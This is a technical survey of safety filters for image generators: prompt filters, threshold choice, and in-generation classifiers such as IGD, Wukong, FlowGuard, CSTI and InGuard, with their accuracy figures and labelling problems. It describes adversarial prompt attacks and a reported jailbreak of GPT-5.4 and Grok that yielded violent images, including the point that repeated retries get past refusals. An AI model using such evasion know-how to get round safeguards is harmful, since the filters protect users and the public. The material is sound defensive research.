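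Latent Guard caught between 52 and 56% of the nudity prompts from three attack methods, but only 20% of those from I2P, a public collection of plain prompts that were not written to evade filters. The perfect score on plain political prompts may be higher because Choi and colleagues' prompts named the person and the flag outright, whereas a prompt can be free of tricks without being explicit. Some I2P prompts may also be labeled "unsafe" without leading to unsafe pictures, which would lower every filter's score.

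A good prompt filter might do better than 40%. The researchers who ran the comparison were presenting a rival method, a step-wise classifier, and had no particular reason to get the best performance from the others. The text classifier dates from 2022 and the other two filters from 2024, and the comparison doesn't include a current large language model as a prompt filter. However, the researchers fitted each filter's threshold to the same harmless prompts they used in the test, which is more favourable than real use. Choi and colleagues also found that putting a capable language model in front of the image generator didn't stop rewording in late 2025.

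### The threshold can make a filter look useless

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested some of the same filters on 647 plain unsafe prompts from I2P and 647 harmless image captions. Judged by accuracy, all of the filters look about as good as random guessing, which would score 50%.

| Filter | Accuracy | AUROC | False-positive rate when it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 57.5% | 88.9% | 44.5% |
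| GuardT2I | 51.7% | 87.2% | 56.9% |
| Latent Guard | 57.3% | 66.9% | 85.6% |
| Text classifier (NSFW-T) | 58.8% | 58.7% | 90.7% |

Of the four filters, the text classifier has the highest accuracy but the lowest AUROC, so choosing by accuracy would select the filter that is worst at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones. GuardT2I has the lowest accuracy, but its AUROC is close to the highest.

A little algebra shows what went wrong with OpenAI's tool. When a test has as many unsafe prompts as harmless ones,

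$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

An accuracy of 57.5% therefore means that the true-positive rate was 15 percentage points above the false-positive rate. If the tool flagged no harmless captions, it caught only 15% of the unsafe prompts. When the threshold is lowered until the tool catches 95% of them, the false-positive rate rises to 44.5% and accuracy becomes (95 + 55.5) / 2, or about 75%.

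The threshold, presumably the default one, was too high for this test, which explains much of the low accuracy. The results for single categories fit this explanation. On prompts about self-harm, the tool's AUROC was 90%, but its accuracy was only 51.5%. A general moderation service has to handle all kinds of text, and its supplier may well prefer missing borderline cases to blocking ordinary conversation.

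A better threshold still wouldn't make the tool a sufficient defence, because no image service could refuse 44.5% of its harmless requests. An operator who uses such a tool should take the raw scores, choose a threshold on a sample of its own traffic, and expect to miss many unsafe prompts. Choosing a new threshold would help the text classifier little, because its AUROC of 58.7% means that its scores barely separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

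AUROC can mislead as well. Yang, Huang and colleagues report the same value, 52.78%, for the accuracy and AUROC of Aliyun's moderation service. The two measures are equal on a balanced test when a tool returns only yes or no. The figure shows that the service's verdicts were poor on these prompts, but not whether they were based on useful scores.

Yang, Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts, all of them sexual. GuardT2I did much better on these than on plain prompts, with an AUROC of 96.9%, and could catch 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 15%. This may be partly because the plain set included categories that GuardT2I ranked less well, such as harassment and illegal activity. It is also likely that machine-made adversarial prompts were easier to tell from tidy captions because they often read strangely. OpenAI's tool distinguished prompts made by one attack method, Ring-A-Bell,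 from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC was lower, at 85%, for prompts from SneakyPrompt, which makes subtle changes designed to get past filters.

A filter's good score on one attack therefore doesn't carry over to other attacks, or even to another test of the same attack. Yang, Huang and colleagues found that GuardT2I caught 95% of the prompts from a method called P4D, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, GuardT2I caught only 48% of P4D prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%. The two teams used different sets of unsafe and harmless prompts, and perhaps different settings. The gap is so wide that neither figure reliably predicts how the filter would perform in a particular service.

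### Harmless words, violent pictures

A prompt can apparently lead to unsafe images even if it contains no unsafe request, hidden or not. The BBC reported such a case in June 2026, in an article that MyJoyOnline also published. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had slightly altered a popular prompt that people used to get funny pictures from ChatGPT. The altered prompt, which Mindgard's founder Peter Garraghan called "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction", didn't specify what the pictures should show. GPT-5.4 responded with graphic violence, sometimes sexualised, including a dead young woman covered in blood and another woman tied up and gagged.

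The BBC did not publish the prompt, so outsiders can't judge how innocent it looks. There is also no count of how many attempts produced such pictures, and Mindgard earns its money by finding problems like this. But the BBC saw how the researchers prompted the model and some of the resulting images, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against that type of prompt. Mindgard said that further small changes to the wording still worked.

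If the description is right, a better check of the user's text wouldn't have solved the problem, because the violent content was added later in the system. It may have come from the language model, which interprets the user's request before the image model draws anything. In that case, a second text check on the instructions the language model sends to the image model might catch it. If the image model added the violence, only a check on the finished or unfinished image would catch it.

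The same prompt can also produce different results in different chatbots and at different times. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that Mindgard's prompt also worked on Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXAI, though Grok's pictures were more stylised than ChatGPT's. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

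That reply is plausible for any system with some randomness in it. Suppose that a prompt gives an unsafe picture with 5% of random seeds, and that a user tries 20 different seeds. The chance of at least one unsafe picture is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or almost two in three. If a prompt filter blocks the prompt, it stops 19 harmless pictures for every unsafe one, and if it allows the prompt, a patient user will probably get what they want. An operator can limit the number of retries or look for accounts that repeat the same request.

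## Choosing what a step-wise classifier reads

A step-wise classifier can distinguish two runs of the same prompt because it examines each run in progress, not just the prompt. Its designer has to choose which of the model's internal values to read (the signal), at which denoising steps to read them, what kind of classifier turns them into a score (the readout), and which training examples to label unsafe.

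An operator's existing output filter mostly fails when run earlier in generation, although reusing it would take the least work. The reasons it fails explain much about the designs researchers have published instead.

### Why an output filter fails on half-finished images

An output filter takes a picture with three colour channels, but the latent has four channels in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 16 in Stable Diffusion 3. The latent has to be decoded first, and the resulting picture is still unlike anything in the filter's training data. Yang, Fan and colleagues ran several off-the-shelf filters on pictures decoded from the noisy latent after 20 of 50 steps. Falconsai flagged every picture, harmless or not. LlavaGuard missed all the unsafe pictures from PixArt and Flux 2. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it flagged 96% of the unsafe pictures but also most of the harmless ones.

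For one generator, the printed results for a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, show a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%, which is impossible on a test set that is half unsafe. If the two figures have been swapped, Qwen missed nearly all of that generator's unsafe images. In any case, the filters fail in opposite directions, so changing the threshold on a single filter wouldn't fix the problem for every model.

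However, these filters were applied to decoded noise. The estimated clean image at the same step is blurred but not noisy. *EDGE-Shield* (Taniguchi, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using image encoders not adapted to unfinished images. Its filter checks for copyrighted characters, real people's faces and artistic styles. The operator supplies reference images, and an encoder turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. During generation, the program decodes the estimated clean image, computes its embedding and stops the run if it is too close to the embedding of any reference image.

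This filter did no better than chance on noisy latents at steps 1 to 3 of Z-Image-Turbo, which needs nine steps. When it read the estimated clean image instead, it reached an AUROC of about 0.86 at step 1. On Qwen-Image, which ran for 50 steps, switching to the clean estimate made a noticeable difference only between steps 20 and 30. Z-Image-Turbo presumably produces a better first estimate because its makers trained it to finish an image in very few steps.

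An unmodified image encoder can sometimes work on previews, but matching against reference images suits things with a fixed appearance, such as a cartoon character. Taniguchi and colleagues had trouble even with artistic styles, reaching an AUROC of 0.65 at best. No single picture can represent violence in general, so an operator who wants to detect it needs a classifier trained on unfinished images.

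### Linear decoding

A company that serves several image models would prefer not to build a classifier for each one. The models' latents differ in shape and in what the numbers mean, so a classifier trained on one model's latents can't directly read another's. FlowGuard (Yang, Fan and colleagues) converts every model's latents into small pictures and uses one classifier for all of them.

FlowGuard replaces the costly usual decoder with an affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant:

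$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at the step being checked, $\hat x_t$ is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants, fitted separately for each image model. For example, if the four channels at one position hold 1.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights for red are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, and the constant for red is 0.1, the red value is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.02 − 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.26.

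The researchers find $W$ and $b$ by minimising the squared difference between the map's output and the real decoder's output for the same latents. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Training also needs no safety labels. They used 2,000 samples per model, but report that 100 latent-image pairs were enough to give recognisable pictures.

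The maps have between 12 and about 310,000 parameters. Connecting every number in a 4 × 128 × 128 latent to every colour value in the small picture would take more than 3 billion weights, so the maps must reuse the same few weights at each position. Mapping four channels to three colours this way would take 12 weights.

Yang, Fan and colleagues justify this crude decoder by pointing out that the real decoder is a smooth function, and that any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point. This doesn't guarantee a small error, because the error grows with the square of the distance from that point and a single linear map has to serve for all latents. The better evidence is that the decoded pictures remain recognisable, although they are blurred and slightly wrong in colour. Recognisable pictures may be all that a safety classifier needs.

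An affine map does nothing to remove noise. Putting the noise equation for the older diffusion models into it gives

$$\hat x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,W z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,W e + b$$

which is a faint version of the decoded picture with decoded noise on top. FlowGuard therefore applies a low-pass filter. It uses a Fourier transform to split the picture into coarse and fine patterns, discards all patterns finer than a fixed limit, and reassembles the rest. Random noise is spread over patterns of every size, while most of what makes a scene recognisable is coarse, so the filter removes more noise than picture. A strict limit also removes small details that might be the unsafe part.

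The same map could instead decode the estimated clean latent. Yang, Fan and colleagues mention that latent as a possible signal, but their published procedure uses the noisy latent. Judging by the results from *EDGE-Shield*, the clean estimate would probably work better for few-step models, and perhaps for other models from the middle of the run onward.

### Training from late to early steps

FlowGuard's shared classifier is ViT-B/16, a standard image model pretrained on ordinary photographs. It can learn to classify noisy images, but not if training begins with the noisiest ones. According to Yang, Fan and colleagues, it may then learn accidental patterns in the noise.

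They therefore start with nearly finished pictures and add earlier steps in four stages:

| Stage | Steps used, of 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49, 45, 40, 35, 30 |
| 2 | 45, 40, 35, 30, 25 |
| 3 | 40, 35, 30, 25, 20 |
| 4 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 20 |

This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Training also adds a small penalty when the classifier gives different scores to two steps of the same run, which discourages it from reacting to noise that changes between steps.

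For comparison, the researchers trained a second version without the stages, at a fixed noise level. Its F1 score peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 at step 49, where the picture is almost clean and should be easiest to classify. The staged version kept improving towards the end and reached 0.95. The two versions differ in both the order of the examples and the range of steps, so part of the gain may come from including late steps. No stage uses anything before step 20, so any earlier check relies on what the classifier learned from later pictures.

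When the system is running, it follows this procedure:

1. Run a denoising step.
2. If the step is on the operator's list of checks, decode the latent with the affine map, apply the low-pass filter and compute a score.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, stop and return no image.
4. Otherwise continue. After the last step, run the ordinary decoder and return the picture.

One score above the threshold is enough to stop a run, so this is equivalent to comparing the highest score with the threshold. An extra check can catch another unsafe image, but it can also cause another false alarm.

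The operator adds a new image model by fitting a new affine map, without changing the classifier. Yang, Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on five models and tested this approach on four others, including Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image.

### A classifier built for latents

An image classifier can also accept latents directly if its first layer is replaced with one that takes as many channels as the latent has. The other layers keep what they learned from ordinary photographs. Alibaba's *InGuard* does this with ConvNeXt-Base, an image network with about 89 million parameters. It classifies the estimated clean latent without decoding it into an image.

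The altered network must first learn what objects look like in latent form. On the hardware that *InGuard* used, each labelled example from a real generation run took 5 to 28 seconds to produce, while encoding an existing photograph took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so the first phase of training uses photographs. An unaltered copy of ConvNeXt, called the teacher, receives a photograph, and the altered copy, called the student, receives the same photograph as a latent. Training adjusts the student until its internal features match the teacher's at several depths. This technique, called distillation, needs no safety labels.

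Photographs can stand in for previews because both use the same latent format, but early previews are blurrier than encoded photographs. A second phase therefore trains the whole network on previews from real generation runs, labelled for pornography, gore and five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The training set includes borderline pictures, such as suggestive but not explicit ones, to teach the classifier where the limit lies.

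Distillation helps most when labels are scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo, a distilled classifier with 5,000 labelled examples scored about as well as an undistilled one with 20,000. With 50,000 examples, distillation added at most one percentage point of F1 on any of the five models tested, so a company with many labelled runs could skip it and lose little.

InGuard runs its step-wise check fairly late, after 4 of 9 steps on Z-Image-Turbo, 5 of 10 on three other models and 9 of 20 on the fifth. This check backs up InGuard's prompt screening, which averages the vectors from the image model's text encoder and passes the result to a small network. The network grades the prompt for pornography and gore and looks for the protected characters.

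The prompt classifier has 6 to 16 million parameters, while the two separate text models that *InGuard* compares it with have 182 and 282 million. But it was more accurate on the developers' own test, probably because the image model's encoder is itself a large language model that has already extracted most of the meaning the classifier needs. InGuard blocks the worst prompts immediately, alters the vectors of less serious ones to make the picture safer, and lets the rest through. The latent classifier then checks every run that starts.

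### Predicted noise

FlowGuard and InGuard both try to recognise content in a picture or a compressed version of one. In August 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues proposed In-Generation Detection (IGD), which instead uses the predicted noise, a set of numbers that doesn't resemble a picture.

IGD takes the predicted noise at step 5 of 50 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, flattens it into a list of 16,384 numbers and feeds it to a network of five fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The network labels the run safe or unsafe, and the program stops it if the label is unsafe. The training set contains 1,400 unsafe prompts, 200 from each of seven categories in the I2P collection, and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs, but no adversarial prompts.

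The idea came from plots of predicted noise for prompts about bicycles, boats, trains, blood, nudity and shootings. Each subject formed its own cluster, and the safe subjects were largely separate from the unsafe ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues then compared sexual prompts from I2P with adversarial versions of them. The two groups formed separate clusters in the text encoder's vectors, which helps to explain how adversarial prompts get past a text filter, but they overlapped in the predicted noise. If the image model would draw the same thing for both kinds of prompt, a classifier trained only on plain prompts may recognise the adversarial ones too.

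The plots used t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions and can make groups look more distinct than they are. The training data also differ in style, because I2P prompts come from users of an online gallery of AI art, whereas the harmless examples are short descriptions of photographs. A network could score well on similar test data by learning to tell art prompts from photo captions instead of unsafe prompts from harmless ones. Operators training such a classifier should include harmless prompts written in the same style as the unsafe ones.

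Most of the signal at step 5 is also irrelevant to safety. The latent is still nearly all noise, so a correct prediction looks much like the random numbers that started the run, whatever the prompt. The five-layer network has to detect the prompt's small contribution to that prediction.

### The difference the prompt makes

Classifier-free guidance offers a way to isolate that contribution, because the model already runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt and once without. Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, or CSTI, is the detector in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, and it works on this pair of runs. It takes the activations of one layer in the middle of the network, $H^p$ with the prompt and $H^{\varnothing}$ without, and subtracts one from the other:

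$$D_t = H^p_t - H^{\varnothing}_t$$

Much of what depends only on the random seed cancels out in the subtraction.

$D_t$ still contains one number per channel for every position in the picture. CSTI reduces each channel $j$ to two numbers, the mean and the root mean square over all $n$ positions $u$:

$$\mu_{t,j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{t,j,u} \qquad \rho_{t,j} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_u D_{t,j,u}^2}$$

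If the prompt changes one of a channel's 64 positions by 8, the mean change is 0.125 and the root mean square is 1. If it changes all 64 positions by 0.125, the mean is the same but the root mean square is only 0.125. The two numbers together therefore distinguish a strong local response from a weak general one, but they don't show where in the picture the response occurred. CSTI caught 86% of unsafe cases at a false-positive rate of 5% with the mean alone, and 94.5% with both.

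The program records these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15. For a layer with 1,280 channels, that makes 2 × 3 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers per run. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated measurements, condenses them to 128. Logistic regression then computes a weighted sum of the 128 values as the risk score, and the program decides once, after step 15.

Each detector covers one concept on one image model and is trained on only 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones. More flexible classifiers, including a small neural network, did no better on average. With so few examples, a flexible classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. The result also suggests that the subtraction removes most of the difficulty, since a weighted sum is enough to separate the cases.

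The choice of layer matters more than the choice of classifier. For violence on Z-Image, CSTI caught 42% of unsafe cases using the first layer and 95.5% using layer 14. The best layer differed between models and concepts, so anyone adapting the method to another model has to search for a good layer, and should use separate data for the search and the final test.

CSTI needs almost no extra computation to get its signal, but only if the model uses guidance. Many few-step models run just once per step, without a separate pass for the empty prompt. The operator of such a model would have to add that pass at each step CSTI uses.

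### Unsafe concepts as queries

CSTI loses positional information when it averages. Wukong, by Liu and colleagues, instead measures how strongly each region of the picture matches each of seven unsafe concepts. It reuses what the image model has learned about matching words to regions.

In an ordinary cross-attention layer, each position in the latent produces a vector called a query, and each word of the prompt produces a key and a value. The better a query fits a key, the more of that word's value the position receives. Liu and colleagues noticed that this fit can reveal unsafe content early. When they compared positions with the word "sexual" during the generation of an image of a naked woman, the area where her body would appear scored higher within about the first ten steps.

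Wukong swaps the roles. The concepts supply the queries $Q$, and the positions supply the keys $K$ and values $V$:

$$F = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns the scores for one concept into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions receive weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "violence", the violence features are 0.7 times the first position's features plus 0.2 times the second's and 0.1 times the third's. $F$ has one row of these combined features for each concept.

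The whole procedure on Stable Diffusion XL runs as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, the text encoder turns one word for each concept into a vector. Two concepts need shorter substitutes: "illegal" for illegal activity and "wound" for self-harm.
2. The image model runs nine denoising steps normally.
3. In step 10, the program takes the features just before the last cross-attention layer and computes $F$, using that layer's own query and key weights.
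4. A few trained layers turn each row of $F$ into a probability for its concept.
5. If the highest of the seven probabilities exceeds 0.5, the program stops. Otherwise it finishes step 10 and continues.

The concepts are fixed in advance, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the user typed any of those words. But one word may not represent a whole category well. For example, a region that will show a burning car may match "violence" poorly, and the trained layers have to correct for that.

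Liu and colleagues tested the parts by removing them. On their own dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.87 when they averaged over positions instead of using attention, and to 0.78 when they removed the main trained layers after the attention step. The image model's weights for matching words to regions are therefore useful, but not enough on their own to serve as a safety classifier.

The paper is inconsistent about how much of Wukong needs training. One passage describes the weights that produce $V$ as newly trained, while another lists only the later layers as trainable and says that $F$ can be computed in advance. An operator can store $F$ for each example and retrain the later layers with little compute only if the second description is right, because under the first $F$ changes during training.

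### Labelling the prompt or the image

IGD's training set labels every I2P prompt as unsafe. When Liu and colleagues generated ten pictures from each I2P prompt with Stable Diffusion XL, only 32% of the pictures were unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaves similarly, most of the runs that IGD learned to classify as unsafe were going to produce a harmless picture.

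A classifier trained this way learns to recognise a kind of request. This can be the right aim if the operator's policy forbids the request itself, and *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* states that CSTI should stop risky inputs even when they would fail to produce the forbidden image. But it loses some of the advantage of examining individual runs, because two seeds for the same prompt get the same label in training and the classifier isn't trained to treat them differently.

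For Wukong, Liu and colleagues labelled the finished pictures. They had a language model write 7,640 prompts about unsafe concepts and generated ten pictures from each, or 76,400 in all. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pictures and re-evaluated any that OpenAI's moderation model classified differently. People checked about 10% of the pictures, mostly those with conflicting labels. Only 54% of the pictures were unsafe. The other 46% are particularly useful for training because their prompts sound unsafe but the pictures are harmless, so a classifier that relies on the wording alone will get them wrong.

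FlowGuard's labels also describe the finished picture. The model Qwen3-VL-32B labelled the training set and was instructed to choose "unsafe" if there was any reasonable doubt, while people labelled the test set. A classifier trained on such cautious labels will probably raise more false alarms than one trained on human judgements, and an operator with a more permissive policy would need to relabel the data.

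Labels taken from the finished picture may not match what the preview shows at early steps, because every step of a run gets the same label. A preview from step 20 is labeled unsafe even if the weapon in the final image has yet to take shape. The classifier then learns either to guess from the surroundings, such as a dark alley, or to ignore the example. Guessing may raise the detection rate, but it may also lead the classifier to flag harmless pictures of dark alleys.

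### What each method requires

The table compares the five methods. None of them trains on adversarial prompts, and none changes the image model's weights.

| Method | Signal and steps | Access needed | New work for another image model | Extra computation | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | Predicted noise at step 5 of 50 | Predicted noise | Train the whole classifier | A small network, run once | 2,800 prompts |
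| Wukong | Internal features at step 10 | Activations and cross-attention weights | Train the whole classifier | About as much time as one denoising step | 70% of 7,640 prompts with ten seeds each, plus harmless captions |
| FlowGuard | Noisy latent, linearly decoded, at several steps | Latents; the decoder's output for fitting | Fit an affine map | An image classifier at every check | About 23,000 labelled runs on five models |
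| CSTI | Activations with the prompt minus those without, at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 | Activations from both guidance runs | Choose a layer; train one detector per concept | Averages at three steps and a weighted sum | 400 per model and concept |
| InGuard's latent classifier | Estimated clean latent, 44–50% of the way through | Latent and predicted velocity | Train the whole classifier | An image classifier, run once | 5,000 to 50,000 labelled examples, plus photographs |

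All five need access to the pipeline. A company that rents an image model and receives only finished pictures can't use any of them unless the supplier runs the check.

FlowGuard is attractive for an operator with many models, partly because all of them can share one classifier and therefore one definition of unsafe content. With the other methods, two models may enforce the same policy differently because their classifiers learned from different data. An operator with a single guided model and few labelled examples has more reason to try CSTI, which can add a new concept with a few hundred prompts. Wukong's seven categories are useful if the response to a flag depends on the type of content.

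Wukong in its published form works only on models with cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux process words and image positions together in joint attention layers, so anyone adapting Wukong to them would first have to work out which weights play the corresponding role. IGD, FlowGuard and InGuard use only numbers that pass between the network and the sampler, which an engineer can collect without knowing how the network is built.

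The step numbers don't carry over to every model either. Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 have no direct counterpart in a four-step model, which may go from almost pure noise to a recognisable picture in a single step. On present evidence, InGuard's clean estimate suits such models best, because its tests covered runs of 9 to 20 steps, though none as short as four.

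## How early and how reliably step-wise classifiers catch unsafe images

In published tests, step-wise classifiers catch most unsafe cases within the first third of a run, and some do so after only five of 50 steps. However, the best scores at step 5 come from tests that label the prompt, where a classifier can do well by recognising a risky request even if it can't predict what the picture will show. Tests that label the finished picture usually give lower scores, mostly measured at steps 10 to 20.

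### Scores after five steps

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested IGD, which reads the predicted noise, on the same 647 I2P prompts and 647 harmless captions they used to test prompt filters. The captions come from COCO, a large collection of photographs with human-written descriptions. The table gives IGD's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 when it reads a single step.

| Step, of 50 | Accuracy | AUROC | False-positive rate when it catches 95% |
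|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 95.5% | 26.1% |
| 10 | 84.5% | 92.1% | 35.1% |
| 15 | 80.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 91.2% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 85.0% | 93.0% | 35.7% |
| 40 | 88.2% | 95.3% | 26.4% |
| 50 | 90.3% | 96.2% | 20.6% |

IGD is about as accurate at step 5 as at step 50, and much less accurate in between. This is odd if IGD detects the content of the final image, because that content becomes clearer with every step. The decline and the recovery are both gradual, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain them.

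The dip would make sense if IGD mainly recognises prompts. At step 5 the latent is nearly all noise, and the prompt is the main systematic difference between two runs. By step 15 the predicted noise also depends on the emerging picture, which varies with the seed and could obscure the prompt's effect. Yang, Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Five attack methods turned 200 sexual prompts from I2P into adversarial ones. IGD did better on these than on plain prompts, with an accuracy of 93.9% and a false-positive rate of 7.4% when it caught 95% of them. But it also did well on the original 200 prompts. To catch 95% of those, it had to flag only 6% of harmless captions, compared with 26% for the 100 sexual prompts in the plain test.

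Chance may explain part of that gap, since the threshold for 100 prompts depends on the five or so with the lowest scores. The 200 prompts may also overlap with the 200 sexual prompts that IGD was trained on, in which case the adversarial prompts would be variations on its training examples. Yang, Huang and colleagues state only that the 200 prompts differ from those in the plain test.

CSTI, which uses the difference between activations with and without the prompt, catches more unsafe prompts at later steps. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* tested it on five image models with the same nudity and violence prompts used to test the prompt filters. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violence prompts from step 5 alone. Its overall rate was 92.2% from step 15 alone and 94.5% from steps 5, 10 and 15 combined.

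As with the prompt filters, the researchers fitted these thresholds to the harmless test prompts. When they instead set the thresholds on 200 other harmless prompts, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 7.5%, the step-5 version flagged 15.9% of the harmless test prompts, the step-15 version 10.4% and the combined version 4.2%. Step 5 contains a strong signal, but a classifier that relies on it alone may raise many more false alarms than in its headline result.

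### What the labels count as unsafe

The tests of IGD and CSTI count every prompt from an unsafe collection as one the classifier should catch, whatever image the prompt produces. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* counts failed attacks as cases to catch as well, on the grounds that they can still spoil the image. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier predicts whether an image will be unsafe.

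Liu and colleagues found that 32% of pictures generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. If that rate also holds for Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 32 of every 100 I2P runs in IGD's test would have ended in an unsafe picture. A classifier that flags 91 of those 100 runs would then be stopping at least 59 harmless pictures, yet the test counts all 91 flags as correct.

Newer models seem to produce even fewer unsafe pictures from these prompts. Alibaba's *InGuard* generated one picture per prompt from several public collections and had a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, judge the results. The table compares InGuard's figures for pornographic images with CSTI's detection rates for nudity. Two of the collections, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, consist of adversarial prompts.

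| Prompt collection | Pornographic images on Z-Image-Turbo | Range across five newer models | Prompts that CSTI flagged on Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 16.5% | 3.2–16.5% | 96.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 11.2% | 1.2–25.5% | 92.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 50.0% | 44.8–60.3% | 99.0% |

The comparison is rough because Z-Image-Turbo is a faster relative of the model that CSTI monitored, and nudity is a broader category than pornography. Even so, the gap for I2P and MMA-Diffusion is so large that most of the runs CSTI flagged would probably not have produced a pornographic picture. The low rates for MMA-Diffusion are unsurprising because its developers tuned the prompts against older models.

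In each of *InGuard*'s groups of harmless prompts, including some written to resemble forbidden content, no more than 3.2% of the pictures were risky. It is therefore reasonable to label ordinary captions as safe, but labelling all I2P prompts as unsafe greatly overstates the number of unsafe pictures.

Several other results suggest that a classifier can pass IGD's test without using the picture. OpenAI's moderation service, which read only the text, reached an AUROC of 88.9% on the same plain prompts, compared with IGD's 95.5%. Yang, Huang and colleagues also trained a version of IGD to sort prompts into seven unsafe categories and one safe one. It recognised 94% of the harmless captions, but no more than 67% of the prompts in any unsafe category. It was much better at separating COCO captions from I2P prompts than at identifying the kind of harm in a prompt, although the unsafe categories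 overlap.

However, IGD apparently responds to a prompt's subject as well as its style. Yang, Huang and colleagues also tested it on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan, chosen because their sentence structure is similar to that of COCO captions. A classifier that could only tell art prompts from photo captions should have failed, but IGD's accuracy was 89.7%. A text filter can also respond to subject, and Detoxify, which reads only the text, scored 99.7% on these prompts.

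A developer can also label each step by what its preview shows. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* runs two ordinary image checkers on the preview, which is the decoded clean estimate at that step, then trains a small network to reproduce their combined score from the latent. This avoids labelling an early preview unsafe because of something that appears only later, but it also means the network isn't trained to predict what the finished picture will contain. The paper describes the clean estimate as a reliable signal, though its training procedure gives more weight to changes in the score near the end of the run.

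### Scores against the finished picture

Wukong's test labels come from GPT-4o-mini, which classified the finished images. Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on most of their own dataset, Wukong-demons, then tested it on the remaining prompts and on two public collections, I2P and CoPro. CoPro contains unsafe prompts and harmless versions of them, all written by a language model. The table gives the results at step 10 on Stable Diffusion XL, with OpenAI's text moderation service for comparison.

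| Test set | OpenAI moderation, AUROC | Wukong, AUROC | Wukong, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong-demons | 0.78 | 0.95 | 94.5% |
| I2P | 0.82 | 0.88 | 85.8% |
| CoPro | 0.84 | 0.94 | 92.3% |

Wukong's lead is smallest on I2P, whose prompts came from real users, whereas Wukong's training prompts were machine-written. The I2P figure is therefore probably the better guide to how Wukong would perform in a public service. It is well below the 0.95 that IGD achieved on I2P prompts when the label depended only on the prompt. The classifiers and image models differ, but this gap would be expected if predicting whether an image will be unsafe is harder than recognising an unsafe prompt.

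On adversarial prompts, Wukong's AUROC was 0.83 for MMA-Diffusion, 0.88 for SneakyPrompt and 0.92 for Ring-A-Bell. No text filter exceeded 0.66 on any of the three. Liu and colleagues call Wukong's drop in performance minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 0.95 to 0.83.

The comparison with text filters also favours Wukong because only Wukong was trained on labels that describe Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's service and NSFW-T without further training, and asked two general-purpose models whether each prompt was safe. Comparing Wukong with a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of its lead comes from using the image model's internal features.

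Wukong's improvement over the first few steps is better evidence that it detects something in the forming picture. After a single step, when almost nothing was visible, its AUROC was above 0.7 on all three test sets, which is roughly what a text filter achieves. It then rose to a peak within the first ten steps. The later features may instead make the prompt easier to read, but IGD's accuracy fell over much the same period, which counts against that explanation.

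Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that Wukong is about as accurate as output filters, but they say in the appendix that they didn't compare the two directly on accuracy because their aim was efficiency. GPT-4o-mini labelled the finished pictures in their test, so it was acting as an output filter itself, and Wukong's accuracy measures how often it agrees with GPT-4o-mini. Finding out which is more accurate would require human labels for the same pictures. *InGuard* similarly describes its latent classifier as nearly as good as an image-level check when the classifier runs about halfway through generation.

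Wukong's reported recall of 0.91 on its own test set is probably an average over the safe and unsafe classes, not the share of unsafe images it caught. For one of the text filters, recall and AUROC match to four decimal places on all three test sets. This happens when a filter gives only yes-or-no verdicts and recall is averaged over both classes. An operator who needs to know how many unsafe images Wukong misses would have to measure it.

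### FlowGuard at step 20

FlowGuard's test labels are the strongest in any of these tests because people assigned them after looking at the finished pictures. Yang, Fan and colleagues built the dataset from about 4,000 prompts and nine image models, and tested the classifier on linearly decoded pictures from step 20 of 50. Its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.90 on the five models used in training and between 0.74 and 0.88 on the other four.

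Since F1 depends on how common unsafe pictures are, even a filter that flags everything can score well if there are many of them. Their share in each test set follows from the printed results. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the unsafe share $u$ is

$$u = \frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

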